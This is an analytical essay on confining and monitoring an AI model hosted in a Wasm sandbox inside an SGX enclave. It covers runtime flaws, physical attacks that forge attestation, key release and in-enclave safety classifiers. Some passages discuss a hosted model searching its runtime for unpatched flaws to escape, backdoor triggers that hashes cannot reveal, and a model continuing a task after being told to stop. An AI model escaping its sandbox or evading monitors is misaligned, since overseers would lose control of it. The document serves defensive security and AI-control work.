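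Wang and colleagues compared WAVEN with unmodified WAMR, which includes the software checks, on an SGX server. Across 30 numerical programs, WAVEN's mean overhead was 10.42%. Results ranged from 30.57% faster to 56.50% slower, depending on how a program used memory. A face-detection network took 176 seconds to process 115 photographs, about 6% longer than the 166 seconds it took with WAMR. When many users trained a text classifier on the same 900 MB dataset, sharing the data made the work up to 2.5 times faster. Without sharing, the enclave had room for only seven users at a time.

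WAVEN adds about 3,000 lines to the trusted code. It also relies on a modified AOT compiler to insert the table lookups into each program, so code from any other compiler could skip them.

### Machine code from a stranger's compiler

The same weakness affects Twine. Ménétrey and colleagues acknowledge that AOT code "can bypass the Wasm sandbox if not compiled in a secure environment". Such code could, for example, call functions outside the enclave without WASI's permission checks. The insurer's limits on files and network addresses would then have no effect, and the guest could use the enclave's full access to the surrounding process. Ménétrey and colleagues propose three remedies.

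One option is to compile the bytecode inside the enclave with a just-in-time compiler. Twine already supports this, and the developer can keep its bytecode secret. This approach is slower, partly because compilation takes time. In WAVEN's tests, WAMR's standard AOT compiler took about 1.5 seconds to compile each small numerical program, and a full inference program is much larger. The compiler also becomes part of the enclave's TCB. Twine's designers had chosen AOT to avoid this.

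Another option is to give the compiler its own enclave, which would receive the bytecode, compile it and send the result to Twine. This keeps the compiler out of Twine's enclave and the bytecode away from the insurer. But someone has to write and audit this second enclave, and every party has to attest it too. AccTEE's design includes a similar enclave for instrumentation.

The remaining remedy needs no compiler in any enclave. The developer and the insurer agree on the hash that the correctly compiled code should have, and Twine checks the code it loads against this hash. Both must know the bytecode beforehand, which a developer might accept because the weights are data and needn't be part of it. But an inference program reveals much of the model's architecture, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list among the things a model owner wants to hide. The two parties would also need to use the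 same compiler version and settings, or their hashes wouldn't match.

If the developer won't show its bytecode, the just-in-time compiler is the only one of the three that the insurer could use today.

Other systems inspect the machine code itself. Ryoan's verifier disassembles a program and rejects it if any instruction could break out of the sandbox. Deflection, a 2021 system, has the compiler add security annotations that a checker in the enclave verifies before the program runs. Neither has to trust the compiler. Ménétrey and colleagues criticise both for being slow and for not running existing programs unmodified. They report an overhead of 100% for Ryoan on genetic data and at most 32% for Deflection.

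WAMR's maintainers were still working out their position on AOT files in early 2026. In February, Isaac Hung reported a flaw he considered fairly severe, which he had found by fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs). In the public thread, *Security vulnerability in WAMR* (Hung, 2026), a maintainer called the report "a good question about WAMR's security model regarding AOT and AOT files" and said the team was reviewing it. An operator that accepts AOT files from strangers needs a clear answer, since a runtime may treat such files as trusted input.

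### Flaws in the runtimes

A trustworthy compiler can't protect the host from a flaw in the runtime. The Bytecode Alliance, the industry group that maintains WebAssembly Micro Runtime (WAMR) and a larger runtime called Wasmtime, announced five security releases for WAMR and four for Wasmtime in 2025. A vulnerability tracker's page on *wasm-micro-runtime* lists five WAMR entries in the public CVE register of software flaws. *Upcoming Security Release for WAMR* (He, 2025) rates the worst flaw in the September release moderate, and He's rating for the November release was the same.

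An earlier WAMR flaw, also of moderate severity, would have mattered to the insurer. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-54126* (2025), a WAMR setting that restricts a module to a list of network addresses allowed every IPv4 address if the list gave an address without the size of its range. An insurer that left out the size would have believed that the model could contact only one server, when it could contact any IPv4 address without having to attack anything. WAMR's maintainers fixed the flaw in July 2025.

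According to the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), Wasmtime's maintainers fixed 12 flaws in one set of releases, three times the number of advisories for all of 2025. Two were critical, seven moderate and three low. A user reported one of the low-severity flaws, and the team found the other 11 in three weeks by having AI agents search the code for possible flaws and then test whether each was real. Crichton (2026) gave users three days' notice of the release in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09*.

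Both critical flaws could let a guest escape from the sandbox. Neither affected Cranelift, Wasmtime's main compiler, on x86-64 processors, which include Intel's SGX chips. Three of the other flaws were in how Wasmtime handled text passed between components. These three are relevant to 2cVM, which relies on the same Component Model to keep its guests apart.

Many of the flaws were old, so the rise in reports doesn't mean that Wasmtime had become less safe. The agents found no new flaws after the second week, which suggests that the team had removed most of what these tools could find in the code they searched, mainly the compilers and the core of the runtime. Later in 2026, RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) reported a flaw in Wasmtime's file restrictions with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, which the maintainers have also patched.

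For an SGX enclave, WAMR's security record matters more than Wasmtime's, because Twine is now part of WAMR and Wasmtime doesn't support SGX. In 2026 the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in WAMR. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-P7DSVPH6 · bytecodealliance/wasm-micro-runtime* (2026), the flaw was reported to the maintainers on 7 May, patched on 24 June and published on 17 August. The model found a second flaw in WAMR, which Anthropic rates as low severity. It is unclear whether the critical flaw would have been exploitable in Twine's configuration, but Twine's threat model assumes that such flaws don't exist.

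The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run and had done original security research along the way. Flaws are also being found faster than they are fixed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. If the insurer lets the model write and run code in the sandbox, the model may be able to search its own runtime for an unpatched flaw.

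Patching the runtime is also harder in an enclave than on an ordinary server. A new version has a new measurement, so the developer's key service won't release the weights until the developer approves it, and the brokers have to accept it too. The insurer may therefore have to choose between running a version with a known flaw and stopping the service until everyone has agreed. The benefit is that nobody can secretly keep using an outdated version, because its measurement would reveal it.

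### What the proofs cover

Wasm has an unusual amount of formal verification for a widely used technology. Researchers have written its rules as mathematics and used proof software to check that they are sound. This shows that a runtime following the rules would isolate its programs, but not that any particular runtime follows them correctly.

Other researchers have verified part of Wasmtime. Its compiler, Cranelift, uses lowering rules to translate its internal instructions into the processor's own, and the proofs check that each translation preserves the meaning. One of the two critical flaws of April 2026 was nonetheless in these rules. According to the Bytecode Alliance, the flaw entered with version 32.0.0, and nobody had updated the mathematical model to include that version's changes. After the team updated the model, verification found the same flaw that the AI search had found. The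 maintainers now plan to run verification on every change to the rules.

These proofs leave much of a runtime uncovered. Of the 11 flaws the AI search found, four were in Winch, a newer Wasmtime compiler, and three were in text handling. Cranelift's lowering rules don't cover either of these areas. WAMR compiles with LLVM, a different compiler framework, so the Cranelift proofs don't apply to it. An insurer that uses Twine today can rely on proofs of Wasm's design, but it has to rely on testing and quick patches for the software that enforces that design.

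### Confinement in the processor

Stockade (Park et al.) would move the sandbox into the processor by adding a "bi-enclave", which blocks access in both directions. When code in a bi-enclave uses an address outside the enclave's own protected memory, the processor blocks the access in the same step where it already checks the owner of a protected page. The compiler doesn't have to insert any checks, so a malicious compiler could no longer give the guest access to the host's memory.

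A bi-enclave accesses files and the network through a separate monitor enclave. The monitor checks each request before passing it to the operating system, and checks the response before returning it. Host and guest can both attest the monitor's code, so neither has to trust a filter that the other controls. Stockade also lets two enclaves share protected memory. In the paper's tests, this cut the time to pass 256 KB between them from 193 microseconds to 12, because the enclaves no longer had to encrypt the data themselves.

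Stockade ran 1.4 to 19.5% faster than software sandboxing, but only on an emulated version of SGX. Its protections need changes to the processor that an operator can't make.

Intel's Memory Protection Keys (MPK), a feature of existing processors, can divide a program's memory into up to 16 domains. Each page carries a domain number, and a processor register determines which domains the running code may use. SGXJail and SGXLock use MPK to keep enclaves out of host memory. Park and colleagues object that the operating system can change the domain numbers and that the program can change the register. An insurer protecting its own machine trusts its own operating system, so the first problem hardly matters to it. The register is a real concern, because a hostile guest could give itself access to host memory unless something stops it from changing the register.

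*A Hardware-Software Co-design for Efficient Intra-Enclave Isolation* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presents LightEnclave, which instead uses MPK to separate components inside one enclave so that, for example, a faulty library can't read an encryption key. An untrusted operating system is a serious problem here, because it could collude with a malicious component to break the separation, as the team showed on a real machine with both SGX and MPK. The developer would have to worry about this if its model shared an enclave with a component from the insurer, which controls the operating system.

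LightEnclave has the processor record each page's domain number when the enclave is created, include it in the measurement, and stop the enclave if the operating system later changes it. LightEnclave also inspects each component's machine code to stop it from raising its own privileges. Separating keys from the rest of a server program added at most 4% overhead. Gu and colleagues measured this on real SGX hardware and added an estimate of the overhead from the processor changes. They tested those changes in Intel's SGX emulator, except for one new memory-access check that the emulator couldn't reproduce.

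| System | What enforces the boundary | What it mainly protects | Measured speed | Hardware tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAVEN | Instructions added by the compiler | Other guests and the host | 10.42% slower than WAMR on average | Real SGX |
| Stockade | Modified processor | The host | 1.4–19.5% faster than software sandboxing | Emulated SGX |
| LightEnclave | MPK and a modified processor | Other components in the enclave | Up to 4% slower when separating keys | Real SGX, with the cost of the changes estimated |

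The speeds are relative to different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. WAVEN is the only one of the three that runs on processors an insurer can buy, but its boundary depends on the compiler inserting it correctly.

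## Protecting the guest from the host

Even a flawless Wasm runtime would protect only the insurer. The developer and the brokers depend on the second premise, that the insurer can neither read nor alter the enclave and that attestation accurately reports what runs there. Intel has always qualified that guarantee. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to the server can break it with less than $1,000 of equipment.

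### What SGX does not promise

SGX does not guarantee that an enclave will run. Four commercial designs for confidential virtual machines, including TDX and SEV, have the same limit. *Confidential Computing* (Bertani et al.) compares them and lists denial of service against the guest as out of scope for all four. For confinement this limit is an advantage, because the insurer can still shut the model down.

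Intel also leaves side channels largely to the guest, as Twine does. In a paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) acknowledges that an attacker can learn from the processor's cache which parts of memory a program is using. The remedy is code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. One of Intel's hardware defences for TDX can make this leak more precise, down to a single 64-byte line of memory. Much of a language model's arithmetic reads the same weights in the same order whatever the prompt. But the model also looks up an entry for each word it receives, so a carelessly written inference program could reveal part of a broker's question.

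Physical attacks are a harder case, because Intel's protection against them depends on the kind of chip.

### What server chips gave up for size

Intel's first SGX processors, which went into PCs, protected enclave memory against both software attacks and physical probing. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that these chips encrypted data differently on every write. They also used a tree of hashes, with its top stored inside the processor and each level checking the one below. Intel later dropped this tree from its server chips.

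Large enclaves needed a deeper tree, which used more memory bandwidth. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a design paper that Intel first published in 2021, explains that each extra level multiplies the protected memory by eight. But the processor must also fetch that level from memory. Going from 256 MB to 512 GB, a factor of 2,048, would have taken about four more levels.

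Server chips instead use AES-XTS, a standard encryption method that is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same. This still protects against someone who sees the encrypted memory only once, such as after a forced restart. But someone who can watch the memory while the enclave is running can recognise repeated values and may eventually work out what they are.

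Without the tree, Intel also needed a new defence against software that tries to reach enclave memory through a second address. Server chips use a spare bit per line in the error-correcting memory to record whether an enclave wrote that line. Ordinary software that reads an enclave's line gets a fixed value, and if an enclave reads a line that something else wrote, the processor disables SGX. When the server starts, firmware checks that no two enclave addresses lead to the same place in memory.

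The table combines the ratings in Intel's two papers. The last column covers chips that can store a short check value with each line of memory, a feature Intel calls cryptographic integrity.

| Threat to enclave memory | Client SGX | Server SGX | Server SGX with cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reads, alters or replays it | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Physical attacker reads it | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
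| Physical attacker alters it | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Physical attacker replays an old copy | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The ratings confirm that the integrity protection described in Intel's support article covers only software attacks. The check values do not prevent replay because an old copy of a line comes with its own valid check value.

Developers can compensate a little. Intel suggests mixing random values into sensitive data, but warns that doing this once only slows the attacker. The values have to change on every write, which takes extra storage. This might be practical for a few keys, but it would be a heavy burden for an inference program with hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

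### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Physical attacks on enclaves used to look expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone with physical access could follow an enclave's memory accesses, because the addresses travel to the memory unencrypted. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000. Companies that relied on TEEs often dismissed the danger because they thought only well-equipped laboratories could carry out the attacks.

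In autumn 2025 two research groups published three much cheaper attacks. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, so the attacker must be able to open the server.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Intel servers affected | 3rd-generation Xeon (SGX) | 3rd-generation Xeon (SGX) | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 (SGX and TDX) |
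| AMD servers affected | None shown | SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP, including Zen 5 chips |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Main result | SGX attestation key | Access to protected memory | Attestation keys and other secrets |

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, building its interposer from second-hand electronics (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). They told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with the key they extracted could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code in the open. They described WireTap as mainly an attack on confidentiality and Battering RAM as mainly one on integrity.

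Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had already broken AMD's protection in 2024 with an attack called BadRAM. Battering RAM, their new attack, works despite the software fixes that Intel and AMD made in response. The university names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to the motherboard, and says that the attack leaves no trace.

TEE.fail extended WireTap to current hardware. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that had Intel's highest trust status. They could then sign attestations for any program on any computer, even one without a TEE. One forged attestation contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's verification at the highest level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of the blockchain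 company Ritual.

They also extracted a private key directly from an application's enclave and used it to obtain the master key of Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its contracts' data confidential. Better protection for the attestation keys alone would therefore not be enough, because the key that decrypts the developer's weights is also held in enclave memory.

NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which matters for AI hosting, relies on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Chuang and colleagues forged the evidence for that virtual machine and could then present a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They demonstrated this on two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's check while running without any TEE protection. The attack did not have to break the GPU's own protections because the workload could run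 on a GPU that had none.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) points out that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. This would be a further obstacle for an intruder, but a server's operator already has that control, and also has physical access if the server is in the operator's own building.

### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD both consider these attacks out of scope. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. Intel can often patch flaws that software exploits, but it told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change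 the memory encryption in existing processors, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

The vendors are right that they had already excluded physical attacks. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, writes that threat models for confidential computing have always done so, and Intel's 2021 paper rated server SGX as unprotected against physical tampering. Schneier, a security researcher, replies that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The Intel paper's introduction partly supports him, since it describes hardware owners who want to tell customers that they can keep their data secret without trusting the owner. A customer who read that passage but not the table of exclusions would expect more protection than the chips provide.

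Schneier's objection is decisive for the insurer's server room because the party the enclave must keep out also controls physical access to the room.

### Guarded buildings and proof of ownership

The usual answer to these attacks is to rely on the data centre's security. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's sites, and argues that installing an interposer there would take several people, any of whom might talk. It concludes that relying on such a site is the most practical choice, but concedes that a government could compel a cloud provider to cooperate in secret, without anyone touching the memory.

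A data centre's physical security does not protect a developer who has been misled about where its model is running. Ordinary attestation does not identify who holds the hardware, so an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and present the machine as part of a reputable data centre.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor addresses this gap. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns, and the remote party compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. A statement forged with a stolen key fails the comparison, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. In tests that included an SGX machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

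Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements. The forum post described its tooling as unfinished, but by September 2026 Sakurai reported that Intel was shipping it with its attestation software. AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies them.

All of these schemes assume that the owner is honest. TEE Anchor's threat model explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. A certificate from the insurer would show only that the server belongs to the company the developer wants to keep out. A certificate from a cloud provider would give more assurance, but the developer and the brokers would then have to trust that provider's staff.

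### New attacks in 2026

Locking the server room offers less protection against attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, which extracts the secret from which their attestation keys are derived. The attack does not affect SGX, but it matters for systems such as 2cVM, which use AMD's confidential virtual machines.

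In April, Intel (2026) responded to a researcher who claimed to have extracted a key that protects SGX secrets on Gemini Lake, an old line of PC processors. Intel said that the work relied on flaws it had already mitigated and on physical access to machines that had not been updated, and that TDX was unaffected. Despite their stronger memory encryption, client chips are evidently not a safe alternative.

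As of 2026, Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic. In the April revision of its paper on memory protection, Intel still rates its server chips as unprotected against physical replay.

### SGX as a product in late 2026

Intel's support article lists SGX for every Xeon generation from the third to Xeon 6 and 6+. EPC capacity depends on the model. Some fifth-generation chips support 512 GB per processor and others only 64 GB. Intel's product list also includes Xeon D, with up to 64 GB, and Xeon E, with at most 0.5 GB. In an older support note, Intel said it had no plans to drop SGX from the supported Xeon Scalable chips.

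The choice of clouds is narrower. Azure retired one SGX series in June 2026 and directed customers to a newer one, DCdsv3. DCdsv3 uses third-generation Xeon processors (Microsoft, 2022), the generation that WireTap and Battering RAM attacked. According to an AI-written answer on Microsoft's support forum (2026), which cites the company's FAQ, Microsoft is not adding DCdsv3 to new regions. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that Alibaba Cloud also rented out SGX virtual machines and IBM offered whole servers with SGX.

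TDX and SGX rely on the same Intel-signed enclave to certify their attestation keys, which is why the TEE.fail attack could forge evidence for either. An operator that moves from SGX to TDX gets a different boundary around the guest but still depends on that enclave.

### Whom each failure harms

If a technician at the insurer reads the enclave's memory, the developer's weights and the medical histories of the brokers' clients are no longer secret. The insurer can then inspect the model, which the enclave was supposed to prevent.

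This leak does not weaken the Wasm sandbox, because its address checks and permission lists do not depend on secrecy. The insurer could use the weights to test the model offline. But the sandbox confines only the copy inside it. If the technician sells the weights, the buyer can run them without a sandbox, which matters to anyone who wanted the model confined because of what it can do.

Altering memory is more dangerous, because the enclave also holds the runtime and its permission lists. The insurer has little reason to weaken a sandbox that protects it, but a dishonest employee might weaken it. Attestation might not reveal the change, because the processor measures the enclave only when it loads.

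A forged attestation harms anyone who relies on a remote machine. The developer's key service could release the weights to a computer without an enclave, and the brokers could send their prompts to that computer. An insurer that owns the server is at less risk because it knows what it installed, but an insurer that rents the server may also be deceived.

A stolen key can also be used to deceive parties with no secrets at stake. A regulator might let the insurer run a powerful model only inside the sandbox and without network access, relying on a signed statement that names the runtime, the module and the policy. With the stolen key, the insurer could produce that statement while running the model as an ordinary program with full network access. To guard against this, the regulator would have to inspect the server in person or require the insurer to use a data centre whose owner the regulator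 trusts.

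## What an operator can know without looking inside

If nobody tampers with the insurer's server and the enclave stays closed, the insurer must decide whether to host the model based only on a signed hash, some public source code and what it can observe from outside. The third premise is that this evidence can be enough, because knowing the attested rules can substitute for inspecting the model.

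### The threat model of confidential inference

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls every machine, network and storage system outside the enclave. The attacker could be an intruder, a dishonest employee or one of the three parties, since each party treats the other two as possible attackers. The developer therefore has to plan for a dishonest insurer and for brokers who try to reconstruct the weights from the model's replies.

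In this design, keeping the brokers' data secret and keeping the weights secret are separate goals, and a system can pursue either one alone. If the brokers trusted the insurer with their prompts, the enclave would need to protect only the weights. In our example they do not, so it must protect both.

Each owner of a secret also needs to check where that secret goes inside the enclave. A broker wants to know that the program uses a prompt only for inference and keeps no copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this check as optional for data, but a broker without it has to trust the developer as well as the hardware.

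The paper's list of threats includes bugs in the enclave program, malicious software libraries, stolen attestation keys and compromised build machines. In all of these, the leak comes from the hardware or software around the model. The paper treats the model only as something to protect, and even where it discusses models with dangerous capabilities, the concern is theft. This scope is reasonable for a paper about confidentiality. But a model could help a broker break into another company's network without violating any of the design's guarantees, so the insurer cannot treat those guarantees as evidence of confinement.

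### A public loader and secret weights

The enclave program in this design is a generic loader that decrypts the weights and runs the model. It contains none of the developer's secrets, because anyone with a copy of the program could extract them.

Twine assumes that the guest program is honest, which is one of the insurer's worries about it. If the guest is a public loader, the insurer can read the inference code instead of relying on that assumption, and only the model's weights and architecture stay secret. One audit would also cover every model that the loader can run.

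But a loader that can run many architectures is more complicated than one written for a single model. The secret architecture file determines which of the loader's functions run and in what order, so an auditor has to consider every file the loader might accept. A bug in how the loader reads these files could let an attacker run code inside the enclave.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also require that the loader do nothing with weights or prompts beyond what inference strictly needs. Read literally, this requirement rules out a safety monitor, since a model can answer a prompt without one. All three parties would have to agree to permit monitoring as well.

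### How the key reaches the enclave

The developer's key management service (KMS) decides which enclaves may decrypt the weights. In the reference design, the key reaches the enclave as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and architecture with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in the KMS. The encrypted files can now go into ordinary storage.
2. The insurer starts the enclave and copies the encrypted files into it.
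3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It obtains a signed attestation that includes the public key.
4. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the KMS and sends the attestation and the encrypted data key. The connection runs through ordinary programs that the insurer controls.
5. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurement with its list of approved enclaves.
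6. If both checks pass, the KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.
7. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that an enclave must not hold weights or user data until the relevant parties have verified it. Each verification request should also include a fresh random number so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.

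Whoever controls the KMS can obtain the weights. A cloud provider's built-in KMS is convenient, but an intruder with administrator access to the developer's account could change the release rules and decrypt everything. A KMS on the developer's own machine avoids this risk, but the developer then has to secure it and write correct attestation checks. The KMS can also run inside the enclave, so the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a RAND report effectively requires this for models whose theft would be most dangerous. The same report requires protection against physical attacks, which Intel's server chips do not fully provide.

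An old loader with a known flaw still produces a valid measurement. If the KMS still approves that measurement, an attacker can start the old loader, obtain the key and exploit the flaw, so the developer has to remove old measurements from the approved list as well as add new ones.

### What a measurement proves

The insurer can learn different things from different parts of the attestation.

| What the insurer wants to know | Evidence | Main weakness |
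|---|---|---|
| Which loader started | The measurement | Says nothing about the loader's quality |
| Which rules the loader enforces | The measurement, if it covers the settings | Someone may leave a setting out |
| Which weights the loader received | A hash of the weights in the signed statement | The hash may not cover everything that matters |
| Whether the model has changed since last month | The same hash as before | Prompts and retrieved documents may have changed |
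| How the model will answer an untried question | None | — |

Gloria Z thinks attestation is perhaps most likely to fail because the measurement is incomplete. A program's behaviour can depend on start-up options and environment variables as well as its code. If the measurement leaves out the options and variables, the operator of a remote machine could disable a safety check without changing the hash. The security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this kind of gap in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system.

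A measurement also describes only the software loaded at the start, which may change later. In a confidential virtual machine, an attacker who took over the guest's operating system could replace a library after the measurement. Wasm reduces this risk because a module cannot rewrite its own instructions, though a flaw in the runtime could still let an attacker change them.

To identify a model, a hash of its weights must cover the shape of each table as well as the numbers in it. The numbers 1 to 6 can fill a table with two rows and three columns or one with three rows and two columns. A hash of the bare list is the same for both, but a model would calculate different results from them. Many systems also round the weights to fewer digits while loading them, to save memory. A hash taken before that step identifies the file but not the rounded numbers the model uses.

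In a two-way sandbox, the processor measures the Wasm runtime, the runtime hashes the loader, and the loader hashes the weights. The insurer can rely on the hash of the weights only if it has checked the loader. This is another reason to want a public loader, because a private one could report any hash the developer chose.

Even a perfect hash lets the operator identify the weights but not learn how the model will behave. The hash of a harmless model looks as random as that of a dangerous one. If someone trained the model to behave badly whenever a rare phrase appeared, its hash would not change when the phrase triggered that behaviour.

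The hash becomes more useful when somebody else has tested the same weights. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, attestable audits, which proves that the model a user is talking to has passed certain security tests. The developer could give an outside auditor full access, and the auditor could publish its results alongside the hash. The insurer would then know that its enclave held the model the auditor had tested. This is probably the closest substitute for inspection available to the operator, although an auditor can try only some of the possible inputs.

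### From source code to measurement

An SGX measurement is a string of 64 hexadecimal digits. To learn anything from it, the insurer needs to know which source code produced it and what that code does.

The source code has to be available to the people who rely on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow it to be shared between only the model owner and the operator, but the brokers would then have to take the owner's and operator's word that the loader keeps no prompts. If the code is open source, the brokers can check this themselves or hire someone to.

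Reading the source doesn't establish what is running, because the program may have been built from different code. If the developer compiles the loader, it could add a function that copies prompts, and if the insurer does, it could add one that copies weights. A compromised build machine could add either without either of them knowing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that tools for building SGX enclaves were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them.

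A reproducible build solves this problem by making compilation produce identical output every time. The developer publishes the loader, and the insurer and the brokers compile the same source code themselves. If their copies match the published one, nobody has added anything during compilation. The method works only if everyone uses identical tools and every stage is reproducible, including the packaging of the enclave.

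Gloria Z notes that fully reproducible builds are not yet the norm. A common alternative is to have an outside service such as GitHub Actions compile the program and sign a record of what it did, but the parties then have to trust that service. They can also use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source code, though this takes expertise and may miss differences.

Commercial products are becoming more open, but not fully. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported in September that Cohere planned to publish its full serving software so that independent auditors could check that it does not log or leak data. Cohere says that it builds its virtual-machine image reproducibly, but that some low-level components from hardware vendors and cloud platforms remain closed. Attestation can show that these components are genuine and at a known version,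 but Cohere's customers cannot read their code.

Public code also needs competent reviewers, as several failures in November 2026 showed. Miller reports that an attacker exploited software flaws to run malicious code inside the protected environment of NEAR AI, which sells private inference. The hardware protection had not failed. Volunteer auditors had reviewed every software image the company had released since July and noticed that some control functions needed no password, but they missed the two flaws that completed the attack. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, also missed a weakness in the encryption offered by Venice, an AI service that relies on these providers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these companies use.

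At Phala, another private inference company, the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so it was not using the protection the company advertised. Miller's examples support open source code, since outsiders could find and report some of the problems. But without a thorough audit, an insurer may be relying on rules that nobody has understood correctly.

### What the operator can no longer see

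An ordinary hosting company can search its logs when it suspects misuse, and it can scan a customer's virtual machine from outside for signs of an attack. *RealmEye* (2026), a study of confidential virtual machines on Arm processors, explains that such scanning is impossible there because the hardware blocks the hypervisor from reading the guest's memory. The insurer loses both methods when it locks itself out of the enclave.

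The loss is greatest for misuse that develops over time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from one of OpenAI's policy staff. A user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or security tools in another. Each question could be innocent, but together they may be part of an attack, which someone who sees only one conversation at a time would miss.

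AI companies disagreed openly about this problem in 2026. Anthropic required business customers of its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days. According to Axios, it acknowledged that customers would dislike the policy but considered it necessary to detect "sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic had helped write the design for confidential inference a year earlier. The two positions are compatible, because a system can hide data from a cloud provider and still let the model's developer keep it. But the policy shows that at least one major developer thought hiding data from everyone was too risky for its strongest models.

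OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across related conversations. The data stay on the customer's infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage under keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer sees the full alert and can choose to share more. The system also looks for misbehaviour by the model, such as continuing a task after someone has told it to stop. The system relies on access controls and encryption keys, and the announcement does not offer attestation as proof that the checks run as described.

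Anthropic later moved closer to this position. In September it announced a system that keeps data in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report. Automated monitoring sends its findings straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

Sending alerts to the customer works well when an employee is misusing the model or an outsider has hijacked an account. It does not help if the customer is the attacker, because a dishonest broker could ignore a warning that only it received. The insurer would therefore need to receive at least a limited alert too, and the honest brokers would have to accept this monitoring.

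### Monitoring from inside the enclave

The usual response to this loss of visibility is to put the monitor inside the enclave, where it can read everything without showing it to a person. Gloria Z, writing as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but not on its behalf, argues that privacy and the prevention of misuse need not conflict. The enclave program could run every prompt through a safety classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise harmful requests. It could send suspicious cases to another private system for a decision and add a summary of each run to a log that nobody can secretly alter. Attestation would show that the program includes these steps.

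For the insurer, the monitor would be one of the attested rules. The insurer would need to know that no prompt could reach the model without passing the classifier, and an auditor can check that in the loader's code. This would not require knowing which broker had asked what.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, similarly argues that such systems can support strong safety checks without making human access routine. Tetali also names unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. If the monitor blocked a broker's question about a drug overdose, the broker might appeal on the grounds that it concerned a legitimate insurance claim. The insurer could not settle the appeal unless the broker agreed to reveal the question.

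In November 2026, OpenAI began testing a product called Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the product runs models in attested environments and is accompanied by Private Safety Processing. OpenAI is both the model owner and the operator, so the product is meant to protect customers from OpenAI. The insurer's case is harder because the operator must also accept someone else's model.

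### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built a working version of attested monitoring to help people who use an AI agent run by a stranger. The stranger may falsely claim to have a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs and outputs.

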